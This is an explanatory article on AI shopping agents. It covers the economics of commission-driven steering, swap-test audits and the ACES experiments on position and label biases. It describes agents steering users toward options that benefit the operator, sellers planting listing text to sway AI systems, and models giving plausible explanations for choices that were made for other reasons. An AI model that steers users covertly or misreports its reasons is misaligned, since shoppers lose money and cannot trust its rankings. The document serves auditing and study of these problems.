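# Can AI shopping agents be trusted to rank products honestly, and how could they be audited?

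## What a comparison agent does and what counts as an honest ranking

A comparison agent is an AI system that finds products for a person, compares and ranks them, and sometimes buys one. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, acts as one when somebody asks it which headphones to get. Alexa for Shopping, the retailer Amazon's assistant, is another example. The operator is the company that runs the agent and writes its instructions.

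Shoppers have long relied on rankings from sources such as review magazines and search engines, but an agent shows them fewer products. In City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails*, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences says the shortlist is usually four to six products and a product left off it is close to invisible. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, many of whom use it to research products and decide what to buy. Letting the agent pay is much rarer. The delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

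### The agents in use in late 2026

General chatbots are the most familiar kind of comparison agent. ChatGPT shows product cards when a question sounds like shopping. Since November 2025 it has also had a slower mode that asks questions first and then writes a buyer's guide (OpenAI, *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI first tried handling purchases in September 2025, with a feature called Instant Checkout, and later turned towards merchants' own apps (Khaama Press, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping*, 2026). It tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, "dots", pay by card for a limited group of US subscribers. Two days earlier, *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* (Moore, 2026) reported another addition, meant to connect businesses with new customers. On 4 November,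 Google began letting Canadians buy inside AI Mode, its conversational search, and its Gemini app, according to the Polish round-up *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

Retailers also run their own assistants. Amazon brought Alexa for Shopping to Canada in November 2026. *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (MobileSyrup, 2026) reports that it compares products, tracks prices and helps fill the cart, and *Amazon launches AI shopping assistant in Canada* (Toneguzzi, 2026) adds that it draws on the customer's shopping history. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, reached Canada the same month. Its US users place larger orders on average, according to *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada* (Rivett, 2026), but this may only mean that bigger spenders are more likely to use it. Larger orders also don't show that shoppers are better off. In a Shanghai Consumer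 Council survey cited by City News Service, 85% of 4,308 respondents had tried AI product selection, and 16% believed that the recommendations accurately matched their needs. The respondents came through the council's own WeChat account, so they may not resemble shoppers in general.

The third kind connects to another company's product catalogue. The main example is Shopify, a Canadian company that provides online store software to millions of merchants. On 13 October 2026 it opened Shop MCP, a connection through which any compatible agent can search more than a billion products, fill a cart and check out. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for linking AI models to outside services.) EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that searching needs no registration key. Shopify has also published Shop.md, instructions that turn an existing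 agent into a personal shopper with access to the buyer's sizes and past orders, according to techAU's *Shopify Digital Stores are now ready for customers' agents to go shopping*.

So a developer with a small program can now become an operator. In its June announcement, *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026), Shopify promised "promoted placements" that would let developers earn money when their agents drive sales, but it gave no date or rates. The catalogue also feeds the big chatbots, and Shopify merchants' products are discoverable in ChatGPT by default, according to The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts for AI channels*.

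### Models, instructions and chance

Nearly all of these agents use a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by making this prediction repeatedly. When it recommends headphones, it is continuing a text that contains the user's request, the product data the agent has fetched and the operator's instructions.

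Those instructions form the system prompt, which the operator places before the conversation and the user normally never sees. It could include "leave out products that are out of stock" or "mention our partner brands first". Search Engine Journal, which tested three models on Shopify's catalogue in October 2026, points out that such instructions are private and differ between agents.

People can reach the same model through a consumer interface or an API (application programming interface). The consumer interface is the public app or website, which adds a system prompt, memory of earlier chats, live search and product cards. The API is the access that the model's maker sells to developers, whose programs send and receive text, mostly without those added features. Researchers like the API because they can send thousands of requests and control every word in them, but what they learn about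 the model this way may not hold for the app.

The same request can also produce different answers. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. In an app, the search results, prices and stored memories change too. Testers therefore repeat a request many times and report the selection rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent picks a given product.

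### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "good headphones under $150".

The request sets a price limit but leaves almost everything else open, such as whether the headphones should be over-ear or in-ear and whether they are for the gym or a noisy office. A careful agent asks for missing details. ChatGPT's shopping research mode, for example, asks about budget, who will use the item and which features matter. An agent that doesn't ask has to guess or rely on what it remembers about the user, and both can go wrong. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the help page for the ordinary product results, describes a user who once said they disliked clowns and is now shown dog costumes with no clown outfits, though they might have been open to one.

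Next the agent retrieves candidates from the web, a catalogue or feeds that merchants supply. Any product it misses at this stage cannot appear in the ranking. Shopify's *Shop MCP*, the documentation of an earlier version that could only search, gives a limit of 30 products per request. The results can also lack variety. When Search Engine Journal searched for "scented candle", one store filled all of the top 20 places. Some shops keep outside agents away altogether, so the best pair under $150 may be on a site that the agent cannot enter. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and Adidas has reportedly moved to stop agents from buying, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*.

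Then it reads the attributes of each pair, such as price, battery life and ratings. Much of this data is second-hand. OpenAI warns that price changes can reach ChatGPT late, that the first price shown may not be the lowest, and that it does not verify reviews or ratings. A label such as "Budget-friendly" may only mean that reviewers often mention good value. Any error in the data carries into the comparison. Search Engine Journal found a water bottle with 447,221 reviews in Shopify's catalogue and 6,537 on the store's own page. Extra charges matter too, since a $145 pair exceeds the shopper's limit if the $150 was meant to include shipping and tax.

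Weighing is harder to judge, because the right answer depends on the person. Take three invented pairs and a shopper who cares only about price, battery life and noise cancelling:

| Headphones | Price | Battery life | Noise cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | 30 hours | Yes |
| B | $140 | 25 hours | Yes, as good as A |
| C | $70 | 40 hours | No |

B is a dominated option because it is no better than A on anything she cares about and is worse on price and battery life. No set of priorities justifies ranking B above A. Whether A or C should rank higher depends on how much she values silence. Regret is the value to the user of the best available option minus the value of the one the agent chose. If A is worth $40 more to her than C after allowing for price, and the agent chooses C, her regret is $40. A language model does not normally calculate regret before it answers, but we can use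 regret to judge the result.

The agent presents its ranking with reasons, but the model writes these by predicting text, so a plausible reason may not be what determined the choice. An agent may favour a product merely because it is first in the list, a position effect, and then praise its battery. The reader also needs to learn, when the ranking is presented, whether a product is a sponsored option, one whose seller pays the operator or the marketplace for prominence or for each sale.

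When a shopper buys a product, the agent also ranks the merchants that sell it. ChatGPT orders them by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product, so a shopper can choose the right product and still be sent to a poor merchant. Operators have put most of their visible safeguards at the next step, payment. ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and requires a face or fingerprint check. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* reports that Shopify tells agents working in a shopper's browser to show the order and get permission before placing it. For Shop MCP, EconoTimes says every order requires the buyer's approval, while Infobae's *Shopify permite que cualquier asistente de IA compre dentro de su catálogo* (2026) describes an optional budget that lets an agent pay by itself,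 up to a weekly, monthly or total cap. The two accounts are compatible if setting the budget counts as approval in advance.

Asking the shopper to approve a purchase protects her from a charge she did not want. It does little about a bad ranking, because the screen shows her the pair the agent ranked first without the better pair it ranked lower.

### What makes a ranking honest

An honest ranking follows the needs, limits and priorities the user has stated, reports the facts accurately and discloses who pays. The headphones request is so short that many rankings can be honest, and one that puts A first is no more honest than one that puts C first. But an honest ranking can't include a $180 pair, put B above A or hide a commission.

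An agent can honestly rank a sponsored product first if it fits the user's request best and the agent says that the seller is paying. Ranking a sponsored product above one that suits the user better is dishonest, even if the agent discloses the payment.

Companies' own quality measures may cover only part of this. OpenAI scored its shopping research on "product accuracy", the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. That is sensible to measure, but a list of five suitable headphones would score 100% in any order, even if undisclosed payments had influenced the ranking.

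Here, "honest" describes the agent's output. Calling a person honest usually says something about their beliefs and intentions, and it is disputed whether language models have either. We can see that an agent ranked product B above product A without settling that dispute.

### Four ways to get it wrong

Suppose the agent recommends B. It may have made a factual error, such as using an old price at which B was the cheaper pair. The model may have an unintended bias, such as favoring whatever comes first in the list. Or B's seller may have misled the agent by filling the listing with claims written to sway AI systems. All three can happen without any disloyalty by the operator, who may be as unhappy about them as the shopper.

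The remaining possibility is steering for the operator. Steering means moving a user towards an option because it benefits someone other than the user. Here the operator gains, perhaps through a commission on B or because B is its own brand. The operator can steer with a line in the system prompt, through training, or by removing A from the candidates before the model sees them. Steering is not always clearly distinct from a quirk, because an operator that discovers a quirk in favour of its best-paying seller can choose not to fix it.

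Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, draw a related distinction between paid advertising, a platform's favouring of its own products, and manipulation by outsiders. The effects look alike, they argue, but the remedies differ: disclosure for the advertising, antitrust enforcement for the self-favouring, better security against the outsiders. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

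P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product that the agent recommends, u is the user's preferences, and c is the situation, including the conversation. The symbol π stands for the commercial intervention, such as a line about a partner brand in the system prompt, and ∅ stands for no intervention. "Do" means that someone deliberately makes that change, as in an experiment. If B comes first in 60% of trials with the line and 35% without it, the influence is 25 percentage points. The formula doesn't include anyone's motive. Errors and quirks that are the same with and without the intervention cancel out, so an agent under no commercial influence can still rank badly.

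A tester can do this subtraction with a swap test, a paired trial that changes one feature that should not matter, such as the order of the list or the sponsor's identity, and checks whether the ranking changes. This is easy through an API because the tester writes both versions. In a consumer interface, the operator controls the system prompt, and an outsider usually has access only to the version the operator chose to run.

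## Why paid advisers may steer and why a ranking is hard to check

An operator that earns commissions has a motive to steer. Economists studied that motive in insurance brokers, doctors and shopping malls long before AI agents existed. They mostly used models, which are simplified markets where one can work out what each party would do. Such a model can show when steering would be profitable, and we can then ask whether comparison agents meet those conditions, but it can't show that ChatGPT steers anyone.

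### What a buyer can find out

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. She can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before she buys, but an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace this classification to the economist Phillip Nelson's 1970 work. The distinction affects how much a buyer can learn from a seller's claims. Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* that advertising informs buyers directly about search qualities but works differently for experience qualities.

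Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after buying them. Car repairs are the usual example. The mechanic knows what the car needs, the owner doesn't, and the mechanic earns more by doing more work. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, so a satisfied customer may have paid for a repair they didn't need. A bad outcome doesn't prove bad service either, because a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up can still start to ache.

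One product can have attributes of every kind, and *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed applying the terms to attributes instead of whole goods. For headphones, price is a search attribute, comfort is an experience attribute, and the factory's treatment of its workers is a credence attribute for nearly everyone.

The agent's advice is also close to a credence good. Someone who buys the recommended pair soon learns whether she likes it, but not whether another pair would have suited her better, because she never tried it and may never have seen it. She could buy several pairs and compare them, but few people would do that for a $100 purchase.

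### How much an interested adviser can tell

Buyers can still learn something from an adviser they suspect, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much. In its model, the adviser knows something the listener doesn't, and he can say anything without penalty. The listener can't verify what he says, but she knows how his interests differ from hers and takes that into account. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

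Suppose the right amount for a shopper to spend on headphones is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $250, and only her adviser knows the amount. He wants her to spend $20 more than is right for her. If she took the figure he gave at face value, he would add $20. She would expect this and subtract $20, so he would add $40, and so on, which means no exact figure he gives can be credible.

The adviser can be believed if his answer is vague. Suppose he can say only "cheap" or "expensive", and the shopper spends $80 when she hears "cheap" and $180 when she hears "expensive". If the right amount is $110, he would like her to spend $130, which is equally far from both. Below $110 he prefers the result of saying "cheap", and above it he prefers the result of saying "expensive", so he has no reason to lie. Her amounts also make sense, since $80 is the middle of the $50 to $110 range that "cheap"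 covers, and $180 is the middle of the $110 to $250 range that "expensive" covers.

If he wants her to spend only $10 extra, he can credibly distinguish three price bands. If he wants $50 extra or more, she spends $150 whatever he says. More generally, the adviser reports only a range, and Crawford and Sobel show that under further assumptions the listener does better as the two sides' interests become more alike. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) likewise state that cheap talk on a single question can inform only if the adviser's incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

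Comparison agents differ from this adviser in important ways. Users often don't know what the operator earns, so they can't tell how much to discount the advice, but they can check many of the facts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can verify information, so an adviser can withhold it but not lie. Much of shopping is closer to the second kind of model. A shopper may notice a misquoted price at the checkout, but an agent can leave out the best pair without saying anything false.

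The adviser also can't commit in advance to a rule for what he reports. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that more outcomes become possible when he can. An operator might try to make such a commitment by publishing its ranking rules and letting outsiders test them.

### How commissions move advice

Crawford and Sobel take the adviser's bias as given. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models bias that comes from sellers' commissions. Two sellers, A and B, each offer to pay the adviser a commission on every sale and then set their prices. One product suits the customer better, but she doesn't know which, and without advice neither is worth buying. The adviser estimates the probability that A is the better match, and this estimate is called q. He also has some reason to care about getting it right, such as a fine, his reputation or his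 conscience, so he gains w more when the customer buys the suitable product than when she buys the unsuitable one.

He recommends A whenever

q ≥ 1/2 − (f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>) / 2w

where f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the commissions. If they are equal, the cut-off is one half and he recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. Now let A pay $10 and B $4, and let w be $20. The cut-off falls to 0.35, so he recommends A even to a customer for whom he thinks B is the better match with 64% probability. If w is only $6, the cut-off is zero and he recommends A to everyone.

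Only the difference between the commissions affects the advice. Two sellers with the same costs have the same incentive to pay, so in the model they offer equal commissions and the advice stays balanced, however large the commissions are. A high commission on the recommended product is therefore weak evidence of steering. An investigator would also need to know what the operator earned on the alternatives.

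When producers' costs differ, the one with lower costs makes more on each sale, so it pays a higher commission and gets more recommendations. Making commissions public shrinks them, because customers trust a recommendation less when they can see that the seller has raised its commission, and the seller then has to charge less. A seller that raises a secret commission gains sales and can keep its price. Disclosure cuts the lower-cost producer's commission by more, so the adviser recommends its product less often. According to Inderst and Ottaviani, this raises efficiency when the adviser cares little about suitability and lowers it when the adviser cares a lot.

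"Efficiency" here adds the sellers' gains to the customer's, so this is a weaker argument for letting some advisers keep their commissions secret than it sounds. In this model, the sellers set prices that take the customer's entire expected benefit, so she doesn't share in the improvement. The result also assumes that customers can infer the bias from the published commissions and that disclosure covers every payment. Inderst and Ottaviani acknowledge that sellers have other ways to reward an adviser, such as paying for research or for training courses at expensive resorts. An operator might similarly receive cheap data or a favourable business deal instead of a commission.

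### Why an intermediary may send people to the wrong shop first

An intermediary can also profit by making people look at more than they wanted to. Supermarkets keep milk at the back, and malls place escalators so that visitors must walk past the shops. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, call this search diversion and examine when it is profitable.

Their basic model has one intermediary and two stores. Each shopper would prefer one of the stores, but only the intermediary knows which. Every visit takes up the shopper's time and earns the intermediary money. The intermediary announces how often it will send people to their preferred store first, and the shoppers decide whether to use it.

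To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 100 shoppers all prefer the same store. A visit there is worth $10 to each of them, and a visit to the other store is worth $1. The time a visit takes costs them between $0 and $10, spread evenly across the shoppers. With accurate guidance, all 100 come, and 90 stop after their preferred store. The other ten, whose time costs less than $1 a visit, go to the other store too. If the guidance is right only half the time, a shopper expects to make one and a half visits worth $10.50 in total, so she comes only if a visit costs her $7 or less.

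| | Always accurate | Accurate half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the preferred store | 100 | 70 |
| Visits to the other store | 10 | 40 |
| Revenue if the preferred store pays $1 a visit and the other $2 | $120 | $150 |
| Revenue if the preferred store pays $2 a visit and the other $1 | $210 | $180 |

Bad guidance drives away 30 shoppers but produces 30 extra visits to the less popular store. The intermediary profits from this when that store is more lucrative. Hagiu and Jullien expect this to be common, because popular stores attract more shoppers and can demand better terms from the intermediary.

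Diversion can also benefit shoppers. It sends a store people who aren't very keen on it, and the store may cut its prices to sell to them.

In this model, every shopper who comes and is diverted still reaches her preferred store in the end and loses only time. A comparison agent could do more harm, because it may show only a few products, or buy one within a budget the shopper has set. If it diverts her, she may never see the better product.

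### When reputation, competition and fees help

Operators can reply that an agent that steers will lose its users. In an extension of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser loses all his future business after a single unsuitable sale. The value of that business then replaces w in the formula. An adviser is therefore harder to sway when he expects a long and profitable future than when he expects his market to shrink. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* concludes that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

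But this argument depends on everybody learning after each sale whether the product was suitable, and shoppers learn only part of that. A person whose new headphones hurt her ears will notice and may blame the agent. If she gets a decent pair when a slightly better one was available, she probably won't find out. So we should expect reputation to prevent recommendations of terrible products much more reliably than recommendations of slightly worse but more profitable ones.

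Diversion has the same problem. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, the intermediary limits diversion because worse guidance drives people away, which only happens if people know how good the guidance is. If they couldn't tell, the intermediary could divert more of them without losing any. Shoppers who understood this would expect guidance no better than chance. Since an operator can't profit from accuracy that nobody can see, an honest one has a commercial reason to want a credible audit.

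Competition between operators can reduce or increase diversion, even when users can observe it. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, model diversion as platforms showing people an advertisement before the content they came for. A new rival reduces diversion if users regard the platforms as close substitutes. If the platforms are moderately different, a new rival can increase diversion, because each user becomes harder to attract and a platform may try to earn more from the users it has. Comparison agents may become weaker substitutes for one another as they store more of a person's sizes, past orders and payment details.

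User fees help because the intermediary loses more revenue with each user it drives away. In the earlier example of 100 shoppers, the preferred store pays $1 a visit and the other pays $2. If the intermediary also charges each user $2 and shoppers can't bypass it, accurate guidance attracts 80 people and earns $260. Guidance that is right half the time attracts about 57 and earns about $237, so accuracy is more profitable. But if the less popular store raises its payment to $6 a visit, diversion is again more profitable, earning about $370 compared with $300 for accurate guidance.

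A subscription therefore weakens the incentive to steer but doesn't remove it. The effect is smaller when users can easily go to the shops themselves, because the operator then can't charge much. In the 2013 model, platforms that charge users a fee have less incentive to divert them than platforms that charge nothing, and platforms that pay people to join have more. If platforms in the model charge a fee, adding a rival doesn't change how much they divert.

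### Hidden weights

Reputation and competition both depend on someone noticing that the advice is bad. This is difficult even for an expert who sees every product the agent considered. Suppose a shopper asks for headphones with "long battery life at a sensible price", and the agent finds four new pairs:

| Headphones | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 30 hours |
| B | $120 | 40 hours |
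| C | $140 | 38 hours |
| D | $100 | 28 hours |

A costs less than D and lasts longer, so D is a dominated option. C is also dominated, because B is better on both counts. Neither should rank first on these two attributes.

Choosing between A and B is harder. B costs $30 more and lasts ten hours longer, so it is the better choice only if the shopper values an hour of battery life above $3. She hasn't said what an hour is worth to her, and most people wouldn't know, so an agent could honestly rank either one first.

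The same uncertainty affects the lower places in the ranking. Four products can be ranked in 24 orders, and six of those put A above D and B above C. If every extra hour is worth the same to her, only five of those six are possible. If an extra hour is worth $1 to her, the right order is A, D, B, C, and if it is worth $5, the right order is B, A, C, D.

The value of an hour is a weight, which is how much an attribute counts in the ranking. The agent doesn't normally show its weights, and a language model may not even contain them as numbers that someone could look up.

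Suppose an hour is worth $2.50 to this shopper. A is then better for her than B by $5. An operator that earns a commission on B adds $6 to B's score, and the agent ranks the four products B, A, D, C. An honest agent that guessed she valued an hour at $3.10 would produce the same list. Both agents could also give the same reason, that ten more hours justify the higher price, so nobody could tell from this one answer which agent was honest.

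Subtle steering is likely to occur in close calls, where an outsider would find either recommendation reasonable. In the earlier example from Inderst and Ottaviani's formula, the commissions changed the advice only when the adviser thought A had a 35% to 50% chance of being the better match.

More precise requests make steering easier to spot. If the shopper had said that an hour was worth $5 to her, putting A first would mean $20 of regret, and ignorance of her preferences couldn't excuse the ranking. But people don't usually tell a shopping assistant their preferences that precisely.

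### What an unlisted attribute can excuse

The operator could defend recommending even C or D, because people care about more than price and battery life. If a shopper values battery life at $3 an hour, A and B are equally good, D is $16 worse and C is $26 worse. But the operator could say that D has better sound, and if that is worth more than $16 to the shopper, D belongs at the top.

This may well be true. A good agent should consider sound quality when a shopper asks for headphones, even if she forgot to mention it, so forbidding agents to use unlisted attributes would make them worse. Sound is also partly a matter of taste, and the shopper can't hear it before she buys. If D turns out to sound no better, the operator can cite its comfort, its warranty or the shop's reliability instead. As more attributes count, it becomes rarer for one product to match or beat another on all of them,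 so a long enough list leaves hardly any dominated options.

The defence fails if she said that only price and battery life mattered, and it looks weak if the agent recommended D for its battery. Reliable listening tests might also show that D sounds worse than A. This evidence would show that the recommendation was bad, but it wouldn't prove that the operator was steering, because faulty data or an unintended quirk could also explain it.

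The law on human advisers makes a similar distinction. Inderst and Ottaviani note that US brokers can face fines for unsuitable advice, but customers can typically get their money back only by showing fraud or a breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's interests first. Both require much stronger proof than unsuitability does.

Collecting thousands of ordinary rankings would give an auditor only limited evidence of steering. If products with high commissions come first unusually often, the operator may be favouring them. But the same pattern could also arise because efficient sellers can afford to pay more commission and may also offer better products.

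A swap test can separate them. The tester changes only whether D's seller pays the operator. The tester doesn't need to know what an hour of battery life is worth or how good D sounds, because neither changes. Likewise, if the payment moves B above A, that is steering, even though either order could have been honest by itself.

Suppose product D comes first in 10 of 200 trials when its seller pays nothing and in 80 of 200 when the seller pays. The operator can't explain the difference by saying D sounds better, because D sounds the same in both sets of trials.

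## How agents choose when no one has paid the operator

A tester needs to know how an agent ranks products when no one has paid before measuring how a payment changes the ranking. An agent that tends to choose the first product on a page will favour some sellers even if nobody has paid for it. Several research teams have looked for such biases by having language models choose products from a shop without instructing them to favour any seller.

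### A shop with shuffled shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues describe ACES, the Agentic e-CommercE Simulator, which pairs an AI agent with a mock online shop. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. The products come from Amazon's public listings and span eight categories, from staplers and toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers tell the agent that the user has given no particular requirements and ask it to judge what would suit a typical person. The prompt doesn't mention partners or commissions.

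For each category, the researchers generated 500 random scenarios. Each scenario shows the same eight products in a new order, with their prices, ratings and review counts raised or lowered. The researchers also assigned labels at random. Between one and four products are marked "Sponsored", one gets the shop's own "Overall Pick" endorsement, and another gets a warning that few are left.

In a real shop, products may be at the top because they sell well or because their sellers paid, so an agent often picking them proves little about the effect of position. ACES places products at random, so if an agent picks a product more often in the top row than in the bottom row, its position must be the cause. A swap test gets the same kind of answer by changing one feature at a time. ACES changes all the features at once and separates their effects afterwards, which needs fewer trials but relies on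 a statistical model being roughly right.

The detailed estimates cover three models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team tested in August 2025 and again in late September. Newer results from Besbes and colleagues cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all released in late 2025. The broad findings are the same. The models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products, but they also respond to labels and positions, and the best position differs by model.

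### From choices to odds

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how someone picks one option from a set. It gives each product a score in each scenario:

U<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>pos</sub>·x<sub>ij</sub> + Σ β<sub>tag</sub>·1(tag<sub>ij</sub>) + β<sub>price</sub>·ln(price<sub>ij</sub>) + β<sub>reviews</sub>·ln(reviews<sub>ij</sub>) + β<sub>rating</sub>·rating<sub>ij</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

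Here i is the scenario and j is the product. The x term represents the product's row and column. Each 1(tag) equals 1 if the product has that label and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds up the labels' effects. Price and review count enter as natural logarithms (ln), so going from $10 to $20 has the same effect as going from $100 to $200. θ is the product's appeal from whatever stays the same in every scenario, such as its brand and picture. ε is a random term for everything else.

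The βs are the coefficients, which the researchers estimate from the model's choices. They correspond to the hidden weights in the headphones example, and the conditional logit describes the choices as if the model used them.

If V is the score without ε, the probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = e<sup>V<sub>j</sub></sup> / (e<sup>V<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>V<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>V<sub>8</sub></sup>)

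For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row is 1.224, and e<sup>1.224</sup> is about 3.4, so a product in the top row has 3.4 times the odds of being chosen that it would have directly below, in the bottom row. Allowing for sampling error, the multiplier is between about 3.1 and 3.7. How much this changes a product's probability of being chosen depends on its starting chance. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, which become 3.4 to 9, or a 27% chance. The same multiplier would raise a 50% chance to 77%.

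Columns matter as well. Suppose all eight products were identical. An agent with no position effect would pick each of them 12.5% of the time. The August 2025 coefficients imply these selection rates instead:

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
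| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

GPT-4.1 strongly favours products in the top left corner. Claude Sonnet 4 favours the middle of the top row and chooses products in the top left corner slightly less often than average. A seller who paid a shop for "the best spot" would therefore get a different benefit from each model.

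### Labels, prices and reviews

All three models favor lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but to different degrees. If an agent picks a product 10% of the time, raising the product's rating by a tenth of a star increases that to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% with GPT-4.1. There is no correct increase, because the user in the experiment has not said how much ratings matter to her.

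The "Sponsored" label lowers a product's chances. A 10% chance of being chosen falls to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label was assigned at random, so it carried no information about quality, and marking a product down for it could make the user miss a better purchase. Sponsored products in real shops also tend to get better places, which can offset this penalty. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sponsored product in the top row still has about three times the odds of an unlabelled one in the bottom row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel. These results are for a label on a shop's page, which is very different from an instruction in the operator's own system prompt.

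The "Overall Pick" endorsement has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the same 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the agents penalise paid promotion but favour the shop's recommendation, although the shop has commercial interests too. A retailer could give the endorsement to its own brand, and an agent with no commercial instructions would still favour that brand.

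Bad information can also get in through reviews. The water bottle that Search Engine Journal found in Shopify's catalogue had about 68 times as many reviews there as on the store's own page. Under the ACES formula, an error that large would multiply the bottle's odds of being chosen by about 6 with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 23 with GPT-4.1. These figures are only illustrative, since the ACES experiments rarely changed a review count by nearly that much, and an agent might find the number suspicious. But they suggest that one wrong field in a catalogue could matter more than any position on the page.

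When products keep their normal prices and only their positions change, agents often concentrate their choices on a few products. Over 1,000 shuffled trials, ACES agents repeatedly chose some products and never chose others. Besbes and colleagues see a risk that sales will concentrate among a few sellers. People spread their purchases partly because their tastes differ, but millions of users could share one model, which would apply the same default preferences wherever they haven't stated their own.

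### Tests with one right answer

The shopper in these trials has no stated preferences, so most of the choices can't be called right or wrong. The team therefore also ran simpler tests in which one answer was clearly best.

In some tests, the agent had an explicit requirement that only one product met, such as a $25 budget for a fitness watch or a request for a pink stapler. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials.

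In other tests, the eight products were identical except for price or rating, which makes all but the cheapest or best-rated one dominated options. An agent choosing blindly would fail 87.5% of the time. The failure rates in three of these tests were:

| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher | Widely varying prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 5.0% |
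| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 28.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 71.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 15.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly do better. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never missed a 1% discount, but it overlooked the better rating four times as often as the version before it.

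Failure rates don't measure how much each mistake costs the shopper. Missing a 1% discount on a $100 product costs $1, which few shoppers would mind. The mistakes behind the 4.3% in the last column could cost more, because prices there typically differed from the average by about a fifth. An auditor who reported only failure rates would make the harmless errors look like the most serious ones.

The researchers also read the models' explanations for their mistakes. Sometimes the model treated all the products as identical, apparently without noticing the price difference. Sometimes it identified the cheapest product and picked another without saying why. In other cases it gave an excuse, such as that it had chosen the "standard" price or that the lower price was probably a display error. A 1% discount is hardly a reason to suspect an error, though a shopper might sensibly be wary of a price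 that looked wrong. These explanations, like any a model gives, may not show what caused the choice.

### Trying to remove the position effect

The team added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to ignore where products appear, but it helped only a little. With Claude Sonnet 4, the top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 in the September trials to 1.039, which still gives a top-row product 2.8 times the odds of being chosen. With GPT-4.1 it fell from 1.076 to 0.977. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more, from 0.659 to 0.420.

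This result suggests that the position effect is a bias rather than a reasonable inference about quality. Shops usually put relevant or popular products first, so an agent that doesn't know the order is random could reasonably treat a high position as a sign of quality. But if the models were doing this, telling them not to should have had a larger effect. Such an inference also wouldn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 prefers the second column to the first.

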